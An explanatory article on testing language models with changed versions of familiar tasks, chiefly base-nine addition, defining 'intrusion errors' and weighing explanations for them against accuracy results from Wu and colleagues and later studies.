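# Familiar answers to changed tasks: base-nine arithmetic and similar tests of language models

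## What counts as a familiar answer to a changed task

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, after which it can answer questions, write code and do arithmetic. The text a user gives it, called the prompt, may contain only a question, or it may begin with a few solved problems of the same kind. The model can infer the rule from these "in-context examples" without further training. The prompt may also ask the model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering, which researchers call a "chain of thought".

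Most written arithmetic is in base ten. If a prompt asks for 27 + 62 and says that all numbers are in base nine, the correct answer is 100, but models sometimes answer 89, the base-ten sum. This error interests researchers more than most wrong sums do because 89 is the right answer to a different and much more common question. Some have read it as a sign that the model has learned to add in base ten but not in general. Judging that interpretation requires a clear definition of which wrong answers count as familiar answers to a changed task.

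Base nine became the standard example after Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested models on it and on ten other altered tasks. Their "default" task is the familiar version, done under the conditions that most text assumes, and their "counterfactual" task is the same task with one rule changed. Base-nine addition is old mathematics, and a model's training data may well include some of it, but much less than it includes of base-ten addition.

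### Bases and carrying

Base ten uses the digits 0 to 9, and each place is worth ten times the place to its right, so 27 means two tens and seven units. Base nine uses only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right, so 27 means two nines and seven units, or 25 in decimal. In base nine, 62 means six nines and two units, or 56 in decimal. The number after 8 is 10 (one nine, no units), and the number after 88 is 100 (one group of eighty-one).

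The sum of two quantities does not depend on the base. Six things and seven things make thirteen things in every notation, as University of Houston's *Arithmetic in Other Bases* points out. The base determines how the total is written. Thirteen is one ten and three, written 13 in base ten, or one eight and five, written 15 in base eight. The base also matters when the digits in a column add up to more than a single digit can express. The solver then moves a full group into the next column, and the size of that group is the base, so "carry the one" means one ten in an ordinary sum and one nine in base nine.

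Here is 27 + 62 in base nine, with the carried digits on top:

```
  1 1
    2 7
+   6 2
-------
  1 0 0
```

In base nine, the right-hand column of 27 + 62 is 7 + 2, which makes one group of nine with nothing left over, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 and the carried 1 make nine again, so we write 0 and carry 1. The third column holds only that carried 1, so the answer is 100. We can check this in decimal, where the two numbers are 25 and 56. Their sum is 81, which is 100 in base nine.

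### Five answers to one sum

Wu and colleagues use this sum in their slides. It is a good choice because different mistakes lead to different answers.

| Answer | How a solver can arrive at it |
|---|---|
| 100 | Add column by column, carrying at nine (correct) |
| 89 | Add column by column, carrying at ten |
| 81 | Convert both numbers to decimal, add 25 + 56, and stop there |
| 108 | Read both numbers as decimal, add them to get 89, then convert 89 to base nine |
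| 80 | Write 0 in the right-hand column, forget the carry, and add 2 + 6 |

The answer 81 comes from a sound method left unfinished. LibreTexts' *Addition and Subtraction with Other Bases*, a page from an open textbook, adds 44 and 42 in base five by converting them to 24 and 22, adding to get 46, and converting that back to 141. A student who stops at 46 has understood the base but not converted the result back. The answer 108 comes from the opposite mistake, which is to add the original numbers as if they were in base ten and then convert the sum, 89, to base nine (one eighty-one, no nines and eight units). The question excludes both answers, because the prompt in the slides includes the instruction to assume that all numbers are in base nine and lists the nine permitted digits. The answer 80 is a slip, an isolated mistake in an otherwise correct procedure.

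By the routes in the table, all three of these wrong answers depend on the number nine. The solver who writes 81 has read 27 as two nines and seven, the one who writes 108 has regrouped a total into nines, and the one who writes 80 has noticed that 7 + 2 fills a column. The route to 89 doesn't depend on nine, and 89 would be correct if the prompt didn't mention base nine.

Of the four wrong answers, only 89 is an intrusion error, meaning a wrong answer to the changed version that would be right for the familiar version. The term doesn't specify what caused the error.

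The answer 89 also contains the digit 9, which base nine lacks. Teachers see both signs in their students' work. XYZ Homework's *Addition and Subtraction in Base Systems* distinguishes using a symbol that the base lacks from using a base-ten rule in another base, and illustrates the second with a student who writes 9 + 9 = 18 in base thirteen, where the answer is 15. Often only one of the two signs is present. When 28 and 35 are added in base nine, the right-hand column makes thirteen, which is one nine and four, and the next column makes six, so the answer is 64. The base-ten answer is 63, which is a valid base-nine numeral. In bases above ten, every decimal digit is valid, so an intrusion error there never contains an invalid one. Searching a model's answers for stray 9s would therefore miss many of these errors.

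Another difficulty with 28 + 35 is that the familiar answer, 63, is only one less than the correct answer, 64. A solver who worked in base nine throughout but miscounted by one in the right-hand column would also write 63. That answer would still fit the definition of an intrusion error, but we couldn't tell from it alone whether the solver had added in base ten or miscounted in base nine. Such a miscount is much less likely to produce the familiar answer to 27 + 62, which is 89, because the correct answer is 100.

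An answer can be an intrusion error even when the steps around it claim to use base nine. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), a study of models used to judge other models' output, deliberately created such errors. It paired a correct, step-by-step base-nine solution with one that claims to work in base nine but adds in base ten. The problems were two-digit additions that OpenAI's GPT-4 got right with sixteen in-context examples but wrong with four, two, one or none.

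### Sums that cannot reveal the error

In base nine, 23 + 14 is 37, because the right-hand column adds up to seven and the next to three. The answer in base ten is also 37, so a model that ignored the base would still be right, and nobody could tell from its answer that it had ignored the base.

A discriminating item is a question whose correct answer differs between the familiar and changed versions of the task. An addition problem in base nine discriminates exactly when at least one column, including any carry into it, adds up to nine or more. If a column adds up to less than nine, the digit is the same in both bases and nothing is carried. If it adds up to exactly nine, the digit is 9 in base ten, but in base nine it is 0 with a carry. If it adds up to more than nine, there is a carry in both bases, but the digits differ by one.

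Just under a quarter of two-digit base-nine sums are uninformative because they have the same answer in base ten. Base nine has 72 two-digit numbers, which make 5,184 ordered pairs. The answers match when the digits in each column add up to eight or less. This is true of 45 of the 81 possible pairs of right-hand digits and 28 of the 64 possible pairs of left-hand digits (which cannot be 0), so 45 × 28 = 1,260 sums have the same answer in both bases. A program that could add only in base ten would score 24% on a random test of two-digit base-nine addition. Wu and colleagues prevented this in their test of 1,000 randomly drawn two-digit sums. For every base except ten, they made sure that each sum had a different answer in that base than in base ten.

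Their notation makes the definitions exact. They treat a task as a function *f* that takes an input *x* under a set of conditions *w*. Here *x* is the pair of numerals and *w* is the base. Write *f*(*x*, ten) for the familiar answer and *f*(*x*, nine) for the correct answer to the changed version. Then:

- *x* is a discriminating item when *f*(*x*, ten) ≠ *f*(*x*, nine);
- an answer *y* is an intrusion error when *y* = *f*(*x*, ten) and *y* ≠ *f*(*x*, nine).

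It follows that an intrusion error can occur only on a discriminating item.

### A stored routine and a parameterised procedure

Comparing two short programs is the easiest way to explain the suspicion that an intrusion error raises. In both, "div" gives the whole-number result of a division and "mod" gives the remainder.

```
add(a, b):
    carry = 0
    for each column, from right to left:
        s = digit of a + digit of b + carry
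        write s mod 10
        carry = s div 10
    if carry > 0: write carry
```

```
add(a, b, base):
    carry = 0
    for each column, from right to left:
        s = digit of a + digit of b + carry
        write s mod base
        carry = s div base
    if carry > 0: write carry
```

When the first function adds 27 and 62, the right-hand column sums to 9. Dividing by ten leaves a remainder of 9 and a carry of 0. The next column sums to 8, so the result is 89. When the second function adds the same numbers with base = 9, the right-hand column leaves a remainder of 0 and a carry of 1. The next column, including the carry, also sums to 9 and leaves the same remainder and carry, so the result is 100. With base = 10, the second function also returns 89.

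The first function is a stored routine, a way of computing answers that works only under the familiar conditions. The second is a parameterised procedure, a general method that takes the rule, here the number base, as an input. Programmers use the second kind every day. The textbook *Modern Computer Arithmetic* (2010) states its algorithm for adding long integers for a base β. The algorithm divides each column's total by β, keeps the remainder as the digit and carries the quotient. The method works unchanged when β is a thousand million, one of the values the book mentions.

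A stored routine differs from a stock of memorised answers. The function add(a, b) contains no sums, yet it correctly adds two fifty-digit numbers that nobody has added before. In their slides, Wu and colleagues distinguish between a model that has memorised particular problems and one that has fitted itself to one variant of a task. New problems of the familiar kind can reveal memorised answers, but they can't reveal a stored routine, because the two functions above agree on every base-ten sum. To tell the functions apart, an investigator has to change the base, which is why researchers ask language models for sums in base nine.

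The slides also describe an intermediate arrangement, with separate functions for base ten, base nine and so on. A model built like that could answer correctly in base nine without having a general method, so success in a single changed base would not establish that the model uses a parameterised procedure.

These functions illustrate what a model might be doing. Whatever a language model does with 27 and 62 comes from training, not from an addition function that someone wrote into it. It consists of a very large number of numerical operations, which may resemble one of these functions closely, loosely or hardly at all.

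### Lists that start at one

The definitions also cover answers that aren't numbers. The programming language Python numbers positions in a list from 0, so `["a", "b", "c"][1]` gives the second item, "b". Wu and colleagues invented a language called ThonPy that matches Python except that it numbers positions in lists and strings of text from 1, as the existing languages MATLAB and R do. In ThonPy the same expression gives "a". A model that has read the description of ThonPy and still answers "b" has made an intrusion error.

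The altered rule can also affect the answer indirectly. One example in the slides sorts the words "ab" and "ba" by the letter at position 1. In Python, that is the second letter, so "ba" comes first. In ThonPy, it is the first letter, so "ab" comes first and the familiar order is wrong.

Some ThonPy questions are uninformative too, because the program gives the same output in Python. Negative positions, which count backwards from the end, work the same way in both languages, so `["a", "b", "c"][-1]` is "c" in either. Wu and colleagues had 969 usable test cases, drawn from a standard collection of short Python programs, in which a model had to work out what a program would output. Only 113 of them gave different outputs in the two languages, and the main test used only those. A model that ran everything as Python could have scored perfectly on the other 856.

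## What such errors could show about a model's procedure

A model that answers 89 when asked for 27 + 62 in base nine gives the same answer as a program that can add only in base ten. But other mechanisms would also produce 89, so the answer doesn't show that the model contains anything like that program.

### The inference in steps

Wu and colleagues write *h*(*f*, *w*, *x*) for the answer a model gives when the prompt describes the task *f*, the conditions *w* and the input *x*. A perfect model's answer would equal *f*(*x*, *w*) for every input under all conditions. They measure how often a real model achieves this under familiar and under changed conditions. With intrusion errors as further evidence, the inference to a stored routine runs like this:

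1. In base ten the model is nearly always right: *h*(*f*, ten, *x*) = *f*(*x*, ten) for almost every *x*.
2. A parameterised procedure that is nearly always right in base ten would do about as well in base nine, provided that base-nine sums are no harder and the prompt has conveyed the base.
3. Base-nine sums are no harder, and the prompt has conveyed the base.
4. In base nine the model is often wrong: *h*(*f*, nine, *x*) ≠ *f*(*x*, nine) for many *x*.
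5. So the model's success in base ten does not come from a parameterised procedure alone.
6. Many of its wrong answers in base nine are intrusion errors: *h*(*f*, nine, *x*) = *f*(*x*, ten).
7. A stored routine for base ten would produce exactly those answers.
8. So the model is running a stored routine for base ten.

Wu and colleagues argue for steps 1 to 5 from accuracy alone, and they conclude only that the models' ability is due "at least in part" to behaviour specific to the familiar conditions. They also found that accuracy on the two versions tended to rise and fall together, which they take as a sign that some of the ability transfers. Step 8 is a stronger claim because it involves inferring a cause from its effect, which works only to the extent that other causes were less likely to have the same effect.

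Step 3 is open to doubt on both counts. Wu and colleagues concede that base-nine sums have slightly more digits on average, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. To find out whether the prompt has conveyed the base, they use a comprehension check, an easier question that also depends on the changed rule. For arithmetic, they ask the model which number comes next. In base nine, 20 follows 18. They use 100 numbers that end in the base's highest digit, which require a carry, and 100 that end in 0, which don't. A model that counted in base ten throughout would get the first hundred wrong and the second hundred right, so a score near 50% in base nine suggests that the prompt has not conveyed the base.

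### Seven ways to arrive at 89

At least seven explanations fit a model that answers 89 when the prompt specifies base nine:

1. The words "base nine" had no effect, and the model did the sum as if they were absent (an ignored instruction).
2. The model had memorised "27 + 62 = 89" and repeated it (a memorised answer).
3. A routine that works only in base ten ran (a stored routine).
4. A parameterised procedure ran, but with its base left at ten (an unset base).
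5. The model computed the base-ten sum as a first step and then failed to convert it (a failed correction).
6. A parameterised procedure ran in base nine, but the model favoured an answer that is common in text over a rarer one (a common answer).
7. The model treated "base nine" as a mistake by the user and answered the question that the user had presumably meant (a suspected mistake).

Longer numbers are the obvious test for memorised answers. There are 90 two-digit numbers, which make 8,100 ordered pairs, few enough for most of the sums to have appeared in a model's training data. Four-digit numbers make 81 million pairs. Wu and colleagues found that as the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base ten than in other bases. They interpret this as an effect of memorisation, since extra digits don't make a sum harder if the model already has the answer.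 But a model is unlikely to have memorised 81 million sums, and a well-practised base-ten routine would produce the same slow decline.

Newer models are even less likely to be recalling memorised answers. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models base-ten additions of up to ten digits, with 32 attempts at each. Every model solved every problem at least once. There are about 80 billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many to memorise, so these models must have computed the sums.

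Wu and colleagues also asked models for notes from well-known tunes in unusual keys, the task where a failed correction is easiest to picture. Musicians often recall such a note in the usual key and then transpose it. A model that did the same would need an extra step in the unusual key, and could do worse for that reason alone. Wu and colleagues reply that relying on this extra step may itself show that the model is fitted to the usual key.

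Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, suggest that the model uses a similarly indirect method for base-eight addition, adding in base ten and then adjusting the digits. For 13 + 35, it would have to change both digits of the base-ten sum, 48, to get the base-eight sum, 50. Ye and colleagues tested Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, and put 32 solved examples before each question.

 

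In 100 such sums, the model changed both digits 16 times, neither digit 68 times, and only the left-hand digit 16 times. Changing only the left-hand digit turns 48 into 58, which is wrong in both bases and contains an 8, which is not a digit in base eight. A stored routine would have returned 48 unchanged. Half-corrected answers like 58 are therefore the best behavioural sign of a failed correction, and interventions inside the network also support that explanation.

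A model might give the familiar answer because it takes the change in the task for a mistake and corrects it. Earlier researchers found that models asked to repeat a sentence containing a typing error often corrected the error. But a prompt that specifies base nine and lists its nine digits doesn't look much like a mistake. This explanation is more plausible for altered versions of famous puzzles, where researchers have tested it.

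### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what to expect if each explanation alone accounted for a model's errors. Most entries are tendencies, and several explanations could apply to the same model.

| Explanation | Comprehension check | More digits | Single columns corrected separately | In-context examples | How common the base is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored instruction | Fails | Base-ten sums at every length | No | Help a lot, by showing the rule | Little effect |
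| Memorised answer | Passes | Base-ten sums disappear | No | Help little | Fewer errors where text contains many sums in that base |
| Stored routine | Passes | Base-ten sums at every length | No | Help little, unless they spell out the steps | No effect, unless common bases have routines of their own |
| Unset base | Passes | Base-ten sums at every length | Rarely | Help a lot, even without steps | Fewer errors if a common base is easier to set |
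| Failed correction | Passes | More half-corrected sums | Yes | Help gradually | Fewer errors in common bases |
| Common answer | Passes | Errors drift away from the base-ten sum | No | Help somewhat | No direct effect; the answer's own frequency matters |
| Suspected mistake | Could pass or fail | Base-ten sums at every length | No | Help a lot, by showing that the change is deliberate | Fewer errors in common bases |

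Results from Wu and colleagues bear on the last two columns. All four of their models did better in bases eight and sixteen, which are common in computing, than in bases nine and eleven, which are closer to ten. A model with only a base-ten routine would have failed equally in all four bases, because base-ten addition gave the wrong answer to every test sum. The models must have also used something else, whether memorised sums, extra routines or a correction that they had more training in for some bases.

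With up to sixteen solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in the changed bases improved but levelled off below its accuracy in base ten. The examples worked through the addition column by column and named the base at each step. If the errors came only from missing the instruction about the base or treating it as a mistake, a few such examples should have raised accuracy to the base-ten level.

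### Common answers and rare ones

The common-answer explanation comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. They start from the fact that training rewards a model for predicting likely text. By Bayes' rule, the best answer to a question is the one that maximises

P(question | answer) × P(answer).

The second factor is how common the answer is in text generally. It shouldn't matter in arithmetic, because only one answer fits the question and the first factor is zero for all others. But a model estimates the first factor imperfectly, so several answers remain possible, and the more common ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it calculated these two factors, not that it does.

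They tested this on tasks with a single correct answer. One was decoding a cipher that shifts every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but 13% when it was an improbable string of words. In another test, they changed one word of an ordinary sentence so that the correct answer ended "a bridge of their owl", but GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". Across such sentences, both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 produced the ordinary version more often than the correct one.

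The same effect appears with numbers. *Embers of Autoregression* includes a counting test, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30, but 17% of the time when there were 29. Training for reasoning did not remove the effect in OpenAI's o1, which works through a hidden chain of thought before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

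If models tend to produce common numbers, they should answer 27 + 62 in base nine with the correct sum, 100, rather than 89, because 100 is a much more common number. A fairer test would compare two nearly identical sums. In base nine, 22 + 27 is 50 and the familiar answer is 49, while 23 + 27 is 51 and the familiar answer is 50. A tendency towards common numbers should cause more intrusion errors on 23 + 27, where the familiar answer is a round number. A stored routine would produce both errors equally often.

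A defender of the explanation could correctly point out that 89 is common directly after "27 + 62 =". But the model would then be giving a memorised answer, and memorised answers should become rarer as the numbers get longer.

### A stored routine or an unset base

Many programming languages let a function's parameter have a default value. A function defined as add(a, b, base = 10) adds in base ten unless the caller specifies another base, so add(27, 62) returns 89 and add(27, 62, 9) returns 100. If a model worked like this, its answer of 89 would come from a fully general procedure that never received the base. Step 8 of the inference would then be false, even if every earlier step except the fifth were true.

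More base-ten answers cannot show whether a model uses a stored routine or a procedure with its base left at ten, because both give the same answer to every sum. The comprehension check cannot show this either, because Wu and colleagues put the check and the sum in separate prompts. A model could count correctly in base nine in one prompt and still leave the base at ten when it adds in the other.

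An investigator could test whether the model has only a stored base-ten routine or can add in base nine but failed to apply the instruction. The prompt could repeat "base nine" beside each number, or begin with a few base-nine sums and their answers but no steps. Neither change teaches the model how to carry at nine, so if it then solved new sums, it must already have had a way to do so. A model with only a stored routine would keep giving base-ten answers.

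Even correct answers would need checking, because a model with only a base-ten routine could convert both numbers to decimal, add them and convert the total back. The investigator should therefore read the model's written reasoning or have it answer without any. The model could also have separate routines for bases nine and eight, so the test should include bases that hardly anyone uses, such as twenty-three. A more direct test would be to change only the network's internal representation of the base and see whether its answer changes from 89 to 100.

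Existing results are mixed. The smallest model that Liu and colleagues tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of three-digit base-seven additions on its first attempt, but 98% at least once in 32 attempts. Only about 14% of random sums of that kind have the same answer in base ten, so a stored base-ten routine alone is unlikely to explain the result. The model had some way of getting base-seven sums right, though it usually failed to use it. However, it may have converted to decimal and back, so the result doesn't establish that it had a parameterised procedure.

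The cipher results suggest the opposite. McCoy and colleagues told GPT-4 how many places each message had been shifted and showed it an example. It decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. If GPT-4 used a general procedure that took the shift as an input, a shift of two should be no harder than one or three. The results fit better with separate routines for common shifts, since shifts of one and three are much more common in text. They fit poorly with a general procedure whose shift was left unset, because decoding with the wrong shift gives gibberish and GPT-4's published mistakes were mostly readable English.

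These results come from a 2023 model that answered without written reasoning. A year later, McCoy and colleagues found that o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks, but a gap reappeared when they made two of the tasks harder. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that o1-mini and GPT-4o, two other OpenAI models, solved every problem in an experiment on number bases, whatever the base. The procedure may therefore differ from one model to the next.

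Some evidence also suggests how a routine could come to depend on one base. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes networks that were each trained to add numbers of up to six digits in a single base. The researchers could read off a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from the base-ten network, and by 3, 5 or 15 from the base-fifteen network. So a network's representation of a number can depend on the base, which would make replacing ten with another base much harder than changing a single setting. But because each network was trained in only one base, it did not need to learn a procedure that takes the base as an input.

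### How much one error counts

An intrusion error is evidence for a stored routine to the extent that a stored routine makes the error more likely than the alternatives do. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to 27 + 62 in base nine, and only three explanations are possible: a stored routine, an unset base, or a slip in a sound base-nine procedure. An investigator considers a slip the most likely, then sees that the answer is 89.

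| Explanation | Probability before | Chance that the wrong answer is 89 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored routine | 20% | 80% | 46% |
| Unset base | 20% | 80% | 46% |
| Slip | 60% | 5% | 9% |

The error is 16 times as likely under a stored routine as under a slip (80 to 5), so it is strong evidence against a slip. It is equally likely under a stored routine and an unset base, so it does not help distinguish between those two. The probability of a stored routine has more than doubled but is still below one half.

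The strength of the evidence also depends on the sum. The familiar answer to 28 + 35 is only one less than the correct one, so a slip may be more likely to produce it. If 40% of slips did, the likelihood ratio would fall from 16 to 2, and a slip would remain the most probable explanation, at 43%.

A second intrusion error on a sum like 27 + 62 would reduce the probability of slips to below 1%, but the stored routine and the unset base would remain equally probable, even after further errors. Suppose the investigator then repeats "base nine" beside each number and the model correctly answers 100. If that answer had a 60% chance with an unset base and a 5% chance with a stored routine, it alone would make the unset base twelve times as probable as the stored routine.

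## Accuracy when the number base or another rule is changed

The most detailed early figures on changed tasks come from Wu and colleagues, who tested four models that were current in early 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. All four are long out of date, so their scores are now of historical interest.

In the eleven tasks, the models added numbers, ran and wrote programs in ThonPy, identified the subject and verb of English sentences with altered word order, and reasoned from premises that contradict common sense. They placed objects in a room whose compass directions had changed, and wrote code to draw things upside down or on their sides. They also worked out chord fingerings for retuned guitars and ukuleles, named notes of tunes in unusual keys, judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and played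 the card game SET with one rule altered. GPT-4 scored lower on the changed version of every task. Its accuracy with written reasoning fell from 98.8% to 82.7% in logic, and from 87.8% to 53.6% in chess, where guessing would score about 50%.

### Two-digit sums in five bases

For addition, the prompt addressed the model as a mathematician, named the base, listed its digits and asked for one sum. In half of the runs, the prompt also included "Let's think step by step" to elicit written reasoning. Each model received 1,000 two-digit sums in each of bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. In every base other than ten, the correct answer to each sum differed from the base-ten answer.

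The table shows the models' accuracy, in per cent, when they answered without written reasoning. The figure in brackets is their score on the comprehension check, in which they had to give the next number.

| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3 (98.0) | 23.4 (90.0) | 100 (100) | 38.4 (91.0) | 63.0 (100) |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.3 (96.5) | 6.6 (77.0) | 100 (100) | 3.8 (56.0) | 17.7 (95.5) |
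| Claude 1.3 | 22.3 (64.5) | 0.2 (47.5) | 99.8 (100) | 6.6 (41.0) | 32.4 (77.5) |
| PaLM-2 | 6.4 (51.5) | 2.2 (53.5) | 98.7 (100) | 3.4 (72.0) | 23.4 (93.5) |

GPT-4 made no mistakes in base ten but got only 23.4% of the base-nine sums right, even though it answered 180 of the 200 base-nine check questions (90%) correctly. Since 100 of those questions needed a carry, it must have carried correctly at nine at least 80 times, which shows that the prompt had conveyed the base.

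However, the model got more help with the check, where the prompt included an instruction to count through the few preceding numbers first. The plain prompt for the sums didn't include any suggestion to show working. A fairer comparison is with the sums that GPT-4 did with written reasoning, where its accuracy in base nine was 38.6%, still far below 90%.

Claude's 0.2% in base nine is much weaker evidence. Claude scored 47.5% on the check, about what a model would score by counting in base ten, so it may have missed the instruction. In base eight, GPT-3.5 scored 96.5% on the check but only 8.3% on the sums. A missed instruction can't explain that result, although GPT-3.5 could still have added in base ten.

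### Written reasoning, solved examples and longer numbers

In further tests of GPT-4, Wu and colleagues varied the length of the numbers and how many solved examples the prompt included. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning in all of these tests.

| GPT-4's accuracy (%) | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, no examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
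| Three digits, no examples | 56.8 | 32.2 | 87.1 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| Four digits, no examples | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Two digits, 1 example | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| Two digits, 4 examples | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| Two digits, 16 examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Written reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy in bases nine, eleven and sixteen but lowered it from 82.3% to 60.2% in base eight. PaLM-2's accuracy fell even in base ten, from 98.7% to 82.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations for such falls. A model told to think step by step may infer that the problem is harder than it is and overcomplicate it. It may instead have memorised answers without being able to derive them, so that it makes mistakes when it has to spell out the steps.

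The second explanation doesn't fit GPT-4 in base eight very well, because one solved example raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. A single example can't contain the whole base-eight addition table, so GPT-4 must already have been able to do most of the single-digit sums but lacked a reliable way of setting out the work.

In base nine, one example helped much less, and GPT-4 needed sixteen to reach 88.4%. This may be because the examples don't show how to work out single-digit sums. The published one, which is for base eleven, adds 25 and 68 column by column and gives 5 + 8 as 12, without showing that thirteen is one eleven and two. A model can copy this layout but still has to work out each single-digit sum itself. If errors in the two columns are independent, 88.4% accuracy on whole sums means about 94% on each column. So the remaining gap in base nine could come from occasional mistakes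 in single-digit sums.

Giving GPT-4 one example lowered its accuracy in bases eleven and sixteen. Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the letters these bases use as extra digits.

GPT-4's accuracy fell with longer numbers in every base, but it fell least in base ten, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorised sums. A simple calculation makes that interpretation less compelling. If a model gets each column right with the same probability, independently of the others, its accuracy on four-digit sums should be the square of its accuracy on two-digit sums. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of base-ten addition, found that one common kind of carrying mistake in newer models largely fits a similar rule.

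For base nine, the rule predicts that GPT-4's accuracy should fall from 38.6% to 14.9%, and it fell to 14.6%. For base ten, the rule predicts 96%, but GPT-4 scored 83.4%, a larger drop than predicted. GPT-4's accuracy may therefore fall more gently in base ten because it starts with fewer mistakes per column, and memorised sums aren't needed to explain the gentler fall. The rule fails badly in bases eleven and sixteen, where it predicts 32% and 55% but GPT-4 scored about 9% in both.

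### Common bases and rare ones

Wu and colleagues attribute the models' better results in bases eight and sixteen to how common these bases are in text. The comparison between bases eight and nine is the clearest test of this explanation, because neither base uses letters. GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base eight and 23.4% in base nine, and Claude scored 22.3% and 0.2%. Some of the advantage in base sixteen could come from its letters, which remind the model that the sum isn't in base ten. About 86% of random pairs of two-digit base-sixteen numerals contain at least one letter.

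With written reasoning, GPT-4's advantage in base sixteen over base nine disappeared as the numbers got longer. Its accuracy with two-digit numbers was 74.0% in base sixteen and 38.6% in base nine. With three digits it did about equally well in both, and with four it did worse in base sixteen (9.1% to 14.6%). This would be expected if GPT-4 had memorised many short base-sixteen sums, although longer numbers also contain more letters, which it may mishandle. GPT-4 was more accurate in base eight than in base nine at every length, so its advantage there probably involved more than memorised two-digit sums.

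A similar effect appears with guitar chords. Guitarists often lower the bottom string from E to D, and GPT-4 did better in this tuning than in the other four altered tunings tested. Without written reasoning, it gave the correct fingering for 22.5% of chords in this tuning, compared with 47.5% in standard tuning and 1.7% when two strings were changed to unusual notes.

### Counting from one and a changed card game

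The gap was similar in ThonPy, the invented language that numbers positions from 1. On the 113 discriminating test cases, GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 58.4% of the programs in Python and 18.6% in ThonPy. Written reasoning raised these figures to 73.5% and 24.8%. The comprehension check used very short expressions, such as the letter at position 4 of "qrstu". GPT-4 got 90.9% of these right with written reasoning, while GPT-3.5 and Claude scored below 40%, so their failures in ThonPy may have come from not understanding the rule.

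In a second programming task, the models wrote programs to match 164 descriptions. For 53 of these, the standard Python solution fails in ThonPy. On those 53, GPT-4's first attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy.

For the other 111 descriptions, the standard Python solution also works in ThonPy, so ignoring the new rule would not have lowered a model's accuracy. But the published averages imply that GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from about 90% to about 81%. GPT-4 may have adjusted positions that needed no adjustment, or the long description of an unfamiliar language may have distracted it. Either way, some of the accuracy lost on a changed task does not come from giving familiar answers.

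SET is played with cards that vary in colour, shape, shading and number. Three cards form a set if, for each attribute, they are all the same or all different. Wu and colleagues showed GPT-4 twelve cards, named two members of a set and asked for the third. In the changed version, exactly two of the three cards had to share a number, while the other attributes kept the ordinary rule. GPT-4 found the right card on all 100 boards under the ordinary rule. Under the changed rule, it found the right card on 21% of boards without written reasoning. With written reasoning, it found the right card on 61% and scored 96% on the check.

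But the changed game is harder even for a player with no habits from the ordinary one. Under the ordinary rule, two cards determine the third. If one shows one symbol and the other shows two, the third must show three. Under the changed rule, the third could show either one or two, so two cards would complete the set and the player has to look for both. Some of the fall from 100% to 61% probably comes from that extra work.

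### How far accuracy can take the argument

The study's main limitation is that its tables report accuracy but not the kinds of mistake. In base nine without written reasoning, GPT-4 got 766 of 1,000 sums wrong, an accuracy of 23.4%. The tables don't show how many of these errors, if any, were base-ten sums, such as 89 for 27 + 62, and how many were slips or unfinished conversions.

Wu and colleagues state that they released their prompts and the models' responses. The count needs only the two numerals and the model's answer to each problem, so a complete record of the addition runs would be enough. Bases eight and nine would be best for the count, because most addition problems in base sixteen contain a letter and so have no base-ten answer.

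The two versions of a task may also differ in difficulty. Wu and colleagues concede that sums are longer in base nine, but the difference is tiny for random two-digit sums, of which 61% have a three-digit answer in base nine and 60% in base ten. They also note that base eleven has an extra digit symbol.

Selecting discriminating items made a bigger difference. It removed every sum without a carry from the base-nine test but left such sums in the base-ten test, where they make up about 24% of random draws. After the selection, about 81% of base-nine sums have a three-digit answer. This made the base-nine test harder, but it can hardly explain GPT-4's result, because GPT-4 got all 1,000 base-ten sums right without written reasoning, and roughly three-quarters of those must have needed a carry.

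The tune scores allow a rough test of whether GPT-4 recalls a note in the usual key and then transposes it. With written reasoning, it named 64.3% of notes correctly in C major and 44.9% in other keys. If it always used these two steps, it transposed correctly only about 70% of the time. On the check, it named the notes of the unusual scales correctly 94.3% of the time, so transposing would have to be much harder for it than naming notes. That is possible, and the 70% estimate is uncertain because the C major score comes from only 56 questions.

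The measured gaps could also understate how much accuracy would fall on a truly unseen change. Wu and colleagues point out that training text probably contains some of the changed versions, such as code for rotated drawings. A model can also undo some changes. If a logic problem about dogs becomes one about headphones, the model can swap the words back and solve the version it knows.

### Later models and other bases

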